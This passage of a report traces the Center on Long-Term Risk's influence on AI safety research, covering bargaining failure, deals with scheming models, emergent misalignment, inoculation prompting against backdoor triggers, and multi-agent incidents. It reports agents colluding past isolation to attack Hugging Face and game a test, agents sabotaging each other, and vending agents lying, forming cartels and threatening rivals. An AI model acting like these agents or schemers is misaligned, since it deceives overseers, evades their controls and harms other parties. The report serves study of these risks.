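The standard economic analysis of war explains why two such systems might make a deal. Suppose they dispute 10 units of resources and a war would destroy 4 of them. If the stronger system has a 60% chance of winning the remaining 6, it would get 3.6 units from war on average, and the weaker system would get 2.4. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger system between 3.6 and 7.6 units is better for both than war.

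The jointly designed successor in *AI 2027* would also solve the problem of broken promises, because neither original system could easily go back on the treaty once the successor was in control. The two systems would still have to agree on a division. The stronger system would like 7.6 units, and the weaker one would like it to accept 3.6. If each has committed to its preferred end of this range, they will fight, even though both would prefer many possible divisions to fighting.

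*AI 2027* gives this possibility little attention, and its rival systems reach agreement in both endings. Kokotajlo and his co-authors may be right that such capable systems would talk before either made a rigid commitment, but Clifton's argument about early commitments is a reason for doubt.

In the first ending, two misaligned AI systems cooperate successfully at humanity's expense, and the result is extinction rather than suffering. The best-known work by a former CLR researcher therefore includes much bargaining between AI systems, but almost none of the bargaining failure that worried CLR. It is closer to the forecasting he was already doing there.

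### Treutlein and other links to laboratories

Johannes Treutlein, who received CLR Fund grants and co-authored the 2021 paper on normative disagreement, later joined Anthropic. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

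This is useful for AI safety in general. It might also help with bargaining, since a system whose goals others can inspect has less private information. But the experiment involved a single model with a hidden goal, and it doesn't show that Treutlein brought an interest in AI conflict with him to Anthropic.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported in a review that the Center for Emerging Risk Research had invested in Anthropic in 2021, partly on CLR's recommendation. Anthropic had launched shortly before and later became a leading AI laboratory. The review does not mention any influence on Anthropic's research in return.

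CLR's known links to Google DeepMind are through Allan Dafoe and other collaborators who already studied cooperation. These links are better evidence of shared interests than of CLR alumni bringing its ideas to the company.

### Making deals with misaligned AI systems

Julian Stastny's work after CLR has the clearest connection to bargaining. At Redwood Research, he wrote *Making Deals with Early Schemers* (2025) with Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris. A schemer is a misaligned AI system that hides its real goals until it has a good opportunity to pursue them. The paper proposes offering a schemer something it wants if it admits that it is misaligned or does honest work on AI safety.

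The case for doing this rests on five premises:

- Developers may build a misaligned system before they have a reliable way to detect one.
- An early schemer would probably fail if it rebelled. It may not gain much by waiting either, because its developers could soon replace it with a model that has different goals.
- Developers can cheaply provide some of what it wants, such as resources to use for its goals later.
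- Its honest help would be worth more to them than the payment.
- The system believes it will get paid, and its developers can eventually tell whether it kept its side of the deal.

If all five hold, a deal can leave both sides better off. Suppose the system values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, and has a 2% chance of success. Rebelling is worth 2 on average. If its developers offer something it values at 5 and it thinks there is a 50% chance they will deliver, the offer is worth 2.5, so the system should accept. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the offer is worth only 1.5, so it should refuse.

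A more powerful system is less likely to accept a deal. A system with a 10% chance of taking over would turn down an offer of 5 even if it trusted its developers completely. Deals are therefore most promising with early systems, and the developers' reputation can matter as much as what they offer.

The main objection is that a misaligned system would have little reason to believe developers' offers. Developers control most of what an AI system sees and often test it in invented situations. If they have made 99 fake offers for every real one and the system cannot tell them apart, it should put the chance that an offer is real at 1%. It also cannot take developers to court if they break their word.

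Developers could respond by publicly promising never to lie when they use certain wording, and letting outsiders check that they keep this promise in tests. They could also give the payment to an independent trustee in advance, and honor small deals so that later models learn of them in training. In the example, the system needs to believe the chance of payment is above 40%. Cutting fake offers to one for every real offer would raise that estimate to 50%, which is enough.

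This reply is good but incomplete. A dishonest developer could invent a public promise, a trustee and a history of past deals, and show them to the system. Outside evidence would help only if the system could check it. The last premise has another weakness, because developers may be unable to distinguish honest safety research from research with subtle, deliberate mistakes. They could delay payment until they have better tools for checking, but the system would then have to trust them for longer.

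Much of this is familiar from Clifton's account of conflict, since the system has private information about its goals and the developers have trouble making a promise it can rely on. Here, though, people are on one side of the bargain. A successful deal would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which is worth doing regardless of any concern about s-risks.

Stastny did this work with two co-authors at Redwood, which CLR did not set up, so it is stronger evidence that CLR's ideas have spread than another CLR paper would be. But Redwood already studied misaligned systems that hide their goals, and other people had already suggested paying AI systems to cooperate. Stastny may have interested his colleagues in bargaining, or they may have given him a new problem where he could apply what he knew.

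Mia Taylor worked on related questions at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where she became research director in January 2025. She left that August, according to CLR's review, which does not list her next job.

### Absorbed by new employers, or still thinking strategically?

These people may have taken up the agendas of the organizations that hired them. Kinniment and Wijk measure AI abilities, which is the purpose of the organization they work for. Garriga-Alonso worked on interpretability at Redwood and FAR.AI, and began studying conflict once he could choose his own projects. Kokotajlo, however, was already a forecaster and chose employers where he could continue forecasting.

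Alternatively, they may have kept a habit of strategic thinking that their publications do not show. CLR researchers spend much of their time considering how others will respond to a threat or a promise, and how an attempt to help might backfire. This habit could influence which dangers Wijk thinks METR should test for, or could have influenced what Kokotajlo said in meetings at OpenAI. CLR also relies on private contacts. For 2026, it planned to ask people it knew at AI companies, among others, for advice on its proposals for safe Pareto improvements, and such conversations rarely leave a public record.

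The second reading is hard to disprove, so it needs positive evidence. Stastny's work at Redwood provides some, because it deals with credible promises, a problem CLR had studied. Garriga-Alonso's return to the topic of conflict provides a little, although it came years later and he gives a different reason for it. For the two METR researchers, the simpler explanation is that they adopted METR's agenda, and showing otherwise would take an account from them or their colleagues.

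Kinniment's comments on the fellowship suggest a more modest influence. She told CLR that it helped her find out what kinds of research she liked and what work she wanted to do in the future.

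## The fellowship's turn to language models, 2024 to 2026

In the first years of the summer research fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), fellows worked mostly on strategy, philosophy and game theory. From 2025 CLR recruited mainly for experiments on language models, and in 2026 most fellows studied the models' personas. AI companies have followed up these experiments, which they rarely did with CLR's earlier research. But the experiments are less directly related to conflict between AI systems than the older work on bargaining.

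### Four fellows from a record number of applicants

For the 2024 fellowship, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received 219 applications and made ten offers (5%). Its call for 2025 announced a "strategic shift" towards experiments in three areas:

- personas, including how training could give a model a malevolent character;
- long interactions between several models, especially models with conflicting goals, and whether short, cheap tests can predict what happens in them;
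- the use of AI assistants for strategy research, and how anyone could check the quality of what they produce.

CLR expected to take two to four fellows, or possibly none, because it had few people to mentor them. It shortened the first stage of the application to attract people interested in AI safety experiments who knew little about s-risks. It also said it was mainly looking for people who were seriously considering a move into s-risk research. Few applicants would fit both descriptions, but those were the people whose careers a fellowship could change most.

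Four fellows started at the end of June. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025), Anders Cairns Woodruff, Arun Jose and Daniel Tan worked on personas. Matthew Hampton worked on "strategic readiness", which is about when and how to act against s-risks without making things worse.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reports a record number of applications in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) but doesn't give the figure. If there were more than 219, fewer than 2% of applicants got a place. CLR says it kept the cohort small to ensure good mentoring and a high standard.

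The review also calls this the fifth summer fellowship. But the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists fellows for every year from 2020 to 2025, which makes this the sixth, so "fifth" is probably a mistake. CLR doesn't explain the difference.

Two of the four stayed with the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in some form. CLR hired Tan, who has been on sabbatical with Arcadia Impact's alignment team since May 2026. The move may become permanent, and CLR no longer lists him among its researchers. Hampton is now one of CLR's research affiliates, who work independently on s-risk topics, and is also studying for a master's degree in Chicago.

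### Choosing the 2026 fellows

CLR again offered eight weeks at £4,925 a month. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026) sets out four stages of selection:

| Stage | Task | Expected time | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short form | as little as 5 minutes | 22 March |
| 2 | longer written questions | 1 to 3 hours | 7 April |
| 3 | research test, paid £350 | about 8 hours | 26 April |
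| 4 | video interview | – | 15 May |

CLR planned to select applicants for the next stage within five days of each of the first three deadlines, and to make its final decisions by 22 May. Applicants for experimental work presented the results of their research test at the interview.

The first application form was much shorter than in 2024, which made it easier for people with no connection to CLR to apply, but the standard for experimental work was higher. In 2025 CLR had told applicants that many past fellows had little or no research experience, but in 2026 it mainly wanted people who had already done research, preferably on language models.

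Personas were now the main topic. CLR was also open to work on safe Pareto improvements, and it expected to take at most one fellow for large-scale strategy. Interactions between models, one of the three areas in 2025, no longer had their own heading.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took eight fellows. Six joined the work on personas: June Hunter, Jord Nguyen, Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, Benjamin Sturgeon, Alejandro Wainstock and Fadi Benzaima. Cadence James took the strategy place. Ching Lam Choi worked on safe Pareto improvements with Nathaniel Sauerberg, the 2022 fellow who had continued to study AI conflict on a CLR grant but is not on CLR's staff.

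The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has published little about what the eight fellows achieved. The newest item on its *Updates* page is the summer update, which came out while the fellowship was still running. CLR's managing director, Tristan Cook, posted the 2025 review on 4 December 2025, so a review of 2026 is not yet due.

More people learned about CLR's work on personas through SPAR, a separate program that matches mentors with people who want to do AI safety research. In the first half of 2026, CLR researchers led three SPAR projects with 15 participants, nearly twice the number of summer fellows. None of the projects was directly about conflict; they covered how training carries over to new situations, a benchmark for techniques that control this, and improvements to inoculation prompting.

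### Why a spiteful AI system would matter

CLR's earlier plan for experiments was closer to its traditional concern. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed measuring properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict. She worried mainly that such systems would deliberately create suffering during a conflict.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) broadens this in two ways in its *Model Persona Research Agenda*. It wants to understand how dangerous traits arise and to steer training away from them, instead of only measuring them. It also considers AI systems that would want to cause suffering even without conflict.

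Sadism, punitiveness and spite in AI systems are linked to s-risk because they could motivate a system to cause suffering. A misaligned system that is indifferent to people might kill them because they are in its way, but it would have no reason to make them suffer. A sadistic system would want suffering for its own sake, a punitive one would inflict it on those it thought deserved it, and a spiteful one would accept a cost to itself to make others worse off. CLR points out that powerful people with such traits have caused a great deal of suffering. It thinks powerful AI systems with similar traits could bring about a future significantly worse than one with nothing of value in it.

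Spite would also make bargaining harder. In the earlier game over 10 units, a system that demands 3 when its opponent demands 7 gets 3, and a clash leaves both at −2. If a spiteful system subtracts *s* units from its own payoff for every unit its opponent has, giving in is worth 3 − 7*s* to it and fighting is worth −2 + 2*s*, so it prefers to fight when *s* is more than 5/9.

At *s* = 0.6, for example, giving in is worth −1.2 to the system and fighting is worth −0.8. It would fight even if it were certain that its opponent had committed to 7, whereas an ordinary system would give in. Spite doesn't rule out agreement, because the system would still prefer an even split, which is worth 2 to it. But it won't back down to avoid a disaster when its opponent has already made a greedy commitment.

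CLR has used grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and the Foresight Institute for unpublished experiments on whether training could accidentally produce spite. The experiments use constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other, so training rewards a system that wants to win exactly as much as one that wants its opponent to lose. The difference would appear only later, in a situation where both sides could gain.

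This is the CLR experiment on personas with the most obvious connection to AI conflict. The published experiments are about the more general question of whether training a model to do one bad thing makes it worse in other ways.

CLR expects that when later training strengthens one trait in a language model, the model will often take on others that usually go with it. This is because language models learn from human writing, in which some traits tend to appear together. This would help explain why training sometimes changes a model's behavior in situations that the training never covered.

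### From insecure code to bad taste

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and five co-authors published *Emergent Misalignment*. They finetuned language models (trained existing models further) on code with security flaws. According to Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, the resulting models wrote insecure code and also became broadly misaligned. For example, they were more likely to promote anti-human views. Similar training on secure code had no such effect.

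Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions from the original paper. Each model answered every question 100 times. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 30 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 50 for alignment. They trained three models in each setting, which produced 2,400 answers per setting.

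In the original paper, models did not become broadly misaligned when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational material. The code was just as insecure, but there was now an innocent reason for writing it. So the models that did become misaligned seem to have learned something about the kind of character who would write such code, as well as how to write it.

In August 2025, Mia Taylor and four co-authors extended the result to reward hacking in *School of Reward Hacks*. They trained models on examples of reward hacking in harmless tasks, and the models became misaligned more broadly. This is more worrying in practice because a model can pick up reward hacking in ordinary training if its developers' scoring is poor, whereas few developers would deliberately train a model on insecure code.

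Woodruff then produced the effect without any bad behavior in the training data. His training examples were questions about taste, with answers that expressed unpopular preferences in art, music, colors, architecture and atmosphere. One answer expresses a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and another praises Soviet-era housing blocks. In a separate test of whether models had acquired unusual tastes, they had to choose between options such as *The Godfather* and *Sharknado*, or the smell of roses and the smell of sewage.

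Models trained on the unpopular preferences became misaligned to some extent, while models trained on popular preferences did not. The simplest explanation of emergent misalignment, that a model copies the malice in its training examples, is therefore incomplete. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still infers bad intent from the examples. Alternatively, any odd training data might weaken the helpful character that developers have given a model. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

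It also doesn't show that bad taste makes a model spiteful. The alignment score combines all kinds of misaligned answers, so a model that gives power-seeking answers and one that gives cruel answers could get the same score. CLR is mainly concerned with the second kind, and in 2026 it decided to narrow its research to malevolent personas.

The fellowship contributed more to some of these papers than to others. Warncke was a fellow in 2024, before *Emergent Misalignment* came out. He had worked as a machine learning engineer, and he says the fellowship was the first time he "seriously engaged with s-risks". He then joined CLR. This is fairly strong evidence that the fellowship changed his direction, although it relies on his own account. One of his co-authors, Martín Soto, is apparently the Martín Soto Quintanilla on CLR's list of 2023 fellows.

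Tan, however, had published on emergent misalignment four months before his fellowship began, so the fellowship cannot have introduced him to the subject, and he might well have kept working on it elsewhere. Woodruff's experiment is more likely to be a product of the program, since CLR lists it among the projects that fellows began there.

### A worked example of inoculation prompting

Tan credits the fellowship with the work that became inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to show an unwanted trait during training so that the trait is weaker afterwards.

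Tan and colleagues first tried this with harmless traits. In one training example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the user asks how many she sold altogether. The answer is correct (48 + 24 = 72), but like every other answer in the training data, it is in Spanish and in all capitals. A developer who wants the capitals but not the Spanish can't use ordinary training, because the model learns both.

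Inoculation prompting adds an instruction, such as "You always respond in Spanish," to the start of the training examples and leaves the questions and answers unchanged. The developer trains the model on these examples, then removes the instruction before using the model. If the developer wanted the model to learn to answer in Spanish but not in capitals, the added instruction would be about capitals instead.

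Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The table gives the share of answers that had only one of the two features, first when the researchers told the model to be a helpful assistant, and then when they also told it to be concise.

| Instruction added in training | Only capitals | Only Spanish | Only capitals (concise) | Only Spanish (concise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
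| None of this kind | 1% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Respond in Spanish | 35% | 4% | 75% | 0% |
| Speak in capitals | 0% | 100% | 0% | 96% |

Inoculating against capitals worked almost perfectly, but inoculating against Spanish was less reliable. Without the request to be concise, 61% of the answers had both features or neither, so the developer in the example would have gotten the desired behavior only about a third of the time.

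Tan and colleagues favor the explanation that the added instruction makes the trait less surprising. Training changes a model to reduce its "loss", which for an answer with probability *p* is −ln *p*. Suppose that a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. The choice of language then adds 4.6 to the loss without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Because so little of this loss remains when the instruction is present, training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general, but the model still learns the capitals because they remain surprising.

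To test this, the researchers first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" speaks Spanish. They then trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, adding only "You are Bob." This reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction did. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals, and the researchers could not explain why. But in a similar experiment with German, the name worked only if the model had already learned what it meant, as the theory predicts.

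The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples for insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In all three, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers once the instruction was removed. A similar-looking instruction that mentioned no bad behavior did not have this effect.

However, the models still wrote insecure code. They mostly failed to learn the malicious character that the instruction had described. This is useful to a developer who wants to teach a narrow skill without its side effects, but not to one who wants to remove the skill itself.

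Tan and colleagues also used the technique against hidden triggers. They mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked with an unusual string of characters, with 6,000 examples of secure code. A model trained on this mixture became misaligned only when the string appeared. The inoculating instruction only had to describe an assistant that is evil when it sees "an unusual token". A developer could therefore protect a model without knowing the trigger or which examples an attacker had tampered with, but would have to suspect that a trigger existed.

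### Where the misalignment goes

Tan and colleagues found that some other instructions, including a harmless one about writing code, could bring the misalignment back in inoculated models. They suggest that these models may still learn the trait but show it only in certain contexts.

The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) support this. The researchers inoculated GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, by training it on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, and compared it with the original model and with one trained on secure code. The inoculated model gave misaligned answers under several instructions, including a harmless one. The harmless instruction is a better test than telling the model to be evil, which openly asks for bad behavior.

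This is a serious weakness for CLR's purposes. A tendency towards spite would do the most damage in a tense negotiation or after a threat, and developers may not think to test a model in those situations. If inoculation hides the trait in ordinary conversation, it could make the problem harder to notice.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since developed a variant called inoculation adapters. According to its *research overview*, they can suppress traits that a written instruction does not reliably bring out, and they create fewer surprising triggers. But versions that preserve more of the desired trait generally suppress the unwanted one less well and produce more hidden triggers.

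### What the AI companies took up

The evidence that OpenAI took up this research is CLR's own statement that the company did follow-up work on emergent misalignment. CLR does not say what prompted that work. The statement suggests that OpenAI was interested in the phenomenon, but not that anyone there shared CLR's reason for studying it.

The connection with Anthropic is better documented. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) appeared in October 2025, the same month as Tan's paper, and presented the same technique under the same name. Two of its authors, Fabien Roger and Samuel Marks, were at Anthropic, and others came from Anthropic's fellowship program, from Redwood Research and from elsewhere.

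Tan and colleagues call this work concurrent and thank Marks for feedback on their own paper. The two groups were therefore in contact, but that doesn't show which had the idea first or whether they reached it independently. So Anthropic's part in this first paper isn't clear evidence that the company adopted an idea from CLR. Anthropic's follow-up work is more likely to reflect CLR's influence, although by then the company could have drawn on its own researchers' paper.

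Wichers and colleagues took a different approach, starting from the difficulty of supervising AI systems well. If developers reward code for passing a few tests, a model may learn to cheat on them, and better supervision can be expensive or impossible. They therefore change the training instructions to match what the flawed scoring actually rewards.

In their main experiment, they trained a model on programming solutions that were written to pass one visible test and nothing else. During training, the instructions asked for code that would work only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every solution it had learned from was a cheat. It had apparently learned the programming language and how to follow instructions without learning to cheat.

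They also tried to stop models from agreeing with users' mistakes, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and writing abusive replies. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct made it less likely to flatter users later, but "respond as if" was much less effective.

They found it useful to choose among instructions by measuring how strongly each one brought out the bad behavior before training. Across four experiments, the correlation between that measure and how well the instruction later worked ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The method failed for one model that had not been taught to follow instructions, because none of the instructions made it cheat before training.

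The experiment with abusive replies comes closest to CLR's interest in malicious traits. The researchers trained a model on online comments that were both persuasive and hostile, with instructions asking for mean or harassing replies. Four of the five instructions led to less hostile replies afterwards than simply asking the model to behave well at the end. But Wichers and colleagues treat hostility as one more unwanted habit that a model can learn from imperfect data. They cite reward hacking, flattery and the cost of good supervision as reasons for the research, and do not connect it with spite, conflict or s-risk.

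Tan's paper also contains little about those subjects. It presents inoculation prompting as a way for models to learn useful behavior from training data without unwanted side effects. Five of its seven authors had been CLR fellows, and CAIF provided part of the funding, but readers would have to look up CLR to learn its priorities. The only author with no CLR affiliation, David Demitri Africa, was at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Tan says the fellowship helped him secure a long-term collaboration with the institute.

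The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is more open about its motives in *A case for model persona research*, which says that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce both s-risks and existential risks. This overlap makes it easier for CLR to find collaborators, because they don't need to share its ethical views. Taylor, for example, led CLR's research for part of 2025 without holding a suffering-focused view. The overlap also lets a company use all of CLR's published work on inoculation prompting without considering why a spiteful AI system might be worse than an indifferent one.

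## How far mainstream safety work took up conflict between AI systems

AI companies' safety papers and experiments are a better guide to whether they worry about conflict between AI systems than their use of inoculation prompting is. A Google DeepMind safety paper from April 2025 left out most harms from interactions between AI systems. By mid-2026 the company was helping to fund research on such harms, and Anthropic had run an experiment in which AI agents sabotaged each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had argued for years that conflict deserved attention, but the companies mainly attribute the change to the growing number of AI agents in use.

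### What Google DeepMind left out

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind intends to keep AI from seriously harming humanity. They sort the risks into four areas:

- misuse, when a user tells an AI system to cause harm that its developer does not want;
- misalignment, when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent;
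- mistakes, when the system causes harm without realizing it;
- structural risks, when harm comes from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to prevent most severe mistakes. They leave out structural risks because each one tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone. They add that some of their research should still help with structural risks. For example, if developers can train a model to meet almost any standard, governments have more freedom in the standards they set.

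It isn't obvious where AI conflict belongs in this scheme. In the earlier game over 10 units, two systems each demand 7 without knowing the other's demand, and both end at −2. Neither user asked for harm and both systems did what their developers wanted, so this is neither misuse nor misalignment. It could be a mistake, since neither system knew that its demand would lead to a clash. It fits the definition of a structural risk less well than one might expect, because changing either system to demand 3 would have prevented the clash, though each developer would prefer the other to make the change. Mistakes and structural risks are both outside the paper's scope, so the case is too. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

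The paper by Shah and colleagues does cover some other kinds of conflict. Using an AI system to blackmail a rival is misuse, and a spiteful system that carries out a threat against its developer's wishes is misaligned. CLR's research on model personas therefore addresses a problem that Shah and colleagues consider part of a developer's job, while its research on safe Pareto improvements mostly does not. This may help explain why AI companies followed up CLR's experiments on personas but rarely its work on bargaining.

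DeepMind had people who knew about the subject. Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's 30 authors, had also worked on CLR's 2021 paper about AI systems with different ideas of fairness.

### Groups of agents as a safety problem

Eight months later, five DeepMind researchers argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) that safety research had concentrated too much on single systems. They suggested that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of many weaker agents with different skills.

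A group of AI agents could do a job that none of them could do alone. To produce a financial report, for instance, one agent could have a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyze the trends. Businesses have a reason to build such groups, because the most advanced models cost more than most tasks are worth. If enough agents joined up, the group might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, since developers usually test one model at a time.

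Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the markets where agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They would keep these markets separate from the open internet and the real financial system and have people check what agents produce before it affects the outside world.

The central danger in this scenario is that agents cooperate well enough to become powerful. Tomašev and colleagues also mention that agents may collude or fail to coordinate, and cite the 2025 report on multi-agent risks that Lewis Hammond led. They add that agents may be copies of one model, which would reduce misalignment within the group. This is less reassuring when the agents work for rivals, because two copies can serve different owners who each want 7 of the same 10 units.

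Some of the protections would still help against conflict. A reputation system gives agents a reason to keep their promises, and audits reduce their private information. But neither stops two agents from committing to incompatible demands.

The $10 million funding call that Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and others launched in June 2026 comes closer to CLR's concerns, although its announcement does not use the word "conflict". In the announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind expects millions of agents from different organizations to communicate, negotiate and trade with one another. One of the call's four priority areas is testing the systems that agents would use to establish their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.

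*Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call from the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists five dangers: conflict, collusion, unstable group behavior, groups that act like agents, and new security weaknesses. It is mainly about agents that different people or companies deploy, which is also the setting for most bargaining failures.

Applicants should be able to explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem. Research on bargaining failure could easily meet this test, since a company will pay for an agent that negotiates well for it but has less reason to pay for one that helps both sides avoid conflict. Grants can be as large as $1 million, so the money would fund at least ten projects. The deadline was in August and the funders expected to announce decisions in the autumn, so it is too early to say how much will go to work on conflict.

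### Seven hundred agents with the same aim

In the best-known incident involving many AI agents, the agents cooperated. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked the company Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and two colleagues investigated the incident for METR.

Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They looked for a way to pass anyway, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

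Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. One agent became an important organizer and gave out about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The organizer noted "too many duplicate efforts", and the agents developed signals for claiming a piece of work or telling others to stop.

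In the terms of Hammond's report, the duplicated work was a mild case of miscoordination and the joint effort was collusion. There was no conflict, because a trick for passing the test would have been just as useful to the last agent as to the first. If OpenAI had let only the ten best agents pass, each would have had a reason to hide its discoveries or sabotage the others' work.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read closely, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The exact figures may be wrong, but the scale of the cooperation is hard to dispute.

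*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) calls this "unsanctioned coordination" and gives a second example, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate tests at the UK AI Security Institute. William Anderson is a research strategist at CAIF. One of his main worries is that many copies of a model could go wrong at the same time.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving, so that one misbehaves on average. If the agents are independent, the chance that ten or more misbehave is less than one in a million. If they all react to the same message in the same way, the average is still one, but there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 misbehave together. A safety team that planned for only a few bad agents would not be prepared for that.

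AI companies have a strong reason to study collusion, because it can defeat their own tests and security. Conflict between agents from different companies may do most of its damage outside those companies. But Anderson warns against treating collusion as the only danger, because different training methods encourage different problems. OpenAI believes the agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained agents to take orders from a coordinating agent. Training agents to compete could make them fight.

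### Agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic has tested what happens when agents have different goals. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) starts from the expectation that agents will increasingly meet in shared software projects, markets and other social settings. The company thinks interactions between agents could eventually become more common than those between people or between people and agents.

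Anderson describes an experiment in which several Claude agents worked on the same software project with slightly different instructions. For example, one agent might have to convert the code to one programming language while another had to convert it to a different one. The agents tried to stop each other and shut each other down, and some escalated to sabotage with malicious software.

This is a clear case of conflict in CLR's sense. The agents could have stopped to ask which language to use, or made two copies of the project. Either would have been better than a wrecked project for whoever had given the instructions. Each agent was already trying to do as it was told, so making it more obedient would not have helped, as CLR had argued about future systems. The stakes were tiny, though, and the agents may have been overeager rather than strategic. The experiment shows that current models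 can get into destructive fights, but not that they make calculated threats or that more capable systems would fail to reach a deal.

Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI systems run competing businesses, gives some evidence of threats. After Anthropic added training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed this training and other training for business tasks, and the behavior disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), the later model Opus 5 broke truces and ignored refunds while setting a record in a vending simulation.

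The result for the earlier model fits a trade-off that CLR's researchers had found in much simpler programs, where the agents that cooperated most widely were also easier to exploit. A company that trains its agents to resist exploitation may make them more likely to bully others. CLR's unpublished research examines the closely related danger that competitive games could make a model spiteful.

The vending results also show why it is useful to separate conflict from collusion, since the same agent did both:

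| Case | What the agents wanted | What they did | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | the same thing, a passing score | duplicated each other's work | miscoordination |
| Hugging Face incident | the same thing, a passing score | worked together against OpenAI's wishes | collusion |
| Shared software project | different versions of the code | sabotaged each other | conflict |
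| Vending simulation | profits for competing businesses | formed cartels | collusion |
| Vending simulation | profits for competing businesses | threatened rivals and broke truces | conflict |

Measures against one failure can make another worse. Letting agents communicate and make firm promises helps them avoid conflict, but it also helps them collude. Isolating the agents would have prevented the collusion at OpenAI, but two isolated agents can't discover that their demands add up to 14.

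Companies rarely report tests of this kind when they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which describes how the company tested the model, covers "multi-agent orchestration", the ability to get several agents to work together on a task. A high score therefore shows that a model can cooperate with agents on its own side. Anderson calls the card's tests of such abilities basic. He says the only other multi-agent test in companies' system cards is Vending Bench Arena, which measures how well a model runs a business against rivals. The threats came to light as a side effect of that test.

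### Concern that did not start at CLR

Other researchers had their own reasons to study interactions between AI systems. In a 2020 research agenda on "human existential safety", Andrew Critch and David Krueger distinguished problems involving one person and one AI system from problems involving many of each, which they called "multi/multi". Shah and colleagues cite this work in a footnote and say there that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment" would be structural risks. DeepMind's researchers therefore had a term for the subject that was independent of CLR's vocabulary and came from people whose stated concern was human survival.

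*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and seven co-authors, appeared the same year. It described a research field that could draw on economics, psychology and other subjects to study how AI could help people and machines find ways to benefit each other. A reader could find this research worthwhile because it might improve traffic systems or trade negotiations, without considering astronomical amounts of suffering.

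The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published its own agenda at the end of 2019, so it could have influenced either work. But influence clearly ran in the other direction too. In its review of 2021, CLR described much of its technical work as "Cooperative AI", and its plans included clarifying the field's basic concepts. CLR's paper with Dafoe gave its ideas about bargaining a place in a new, academically respectable field, and brought that field some researchers who thought a lot about threats.

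The spread of AI agents has probably done more than any of these papers to make the subject mainstream. Companies now sell systems that write code, buy things and contact other companies' systems, and governments have started to respond. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) explains why governing groups of agents differs from governing single ones, and has a chapter on agents under "singular governance". An organization that controls all the agents can settle a dispute between them by changing their instructions. Rival companies or countries can't rely on this, and CLR worries most about cases where no higher authority can step in.

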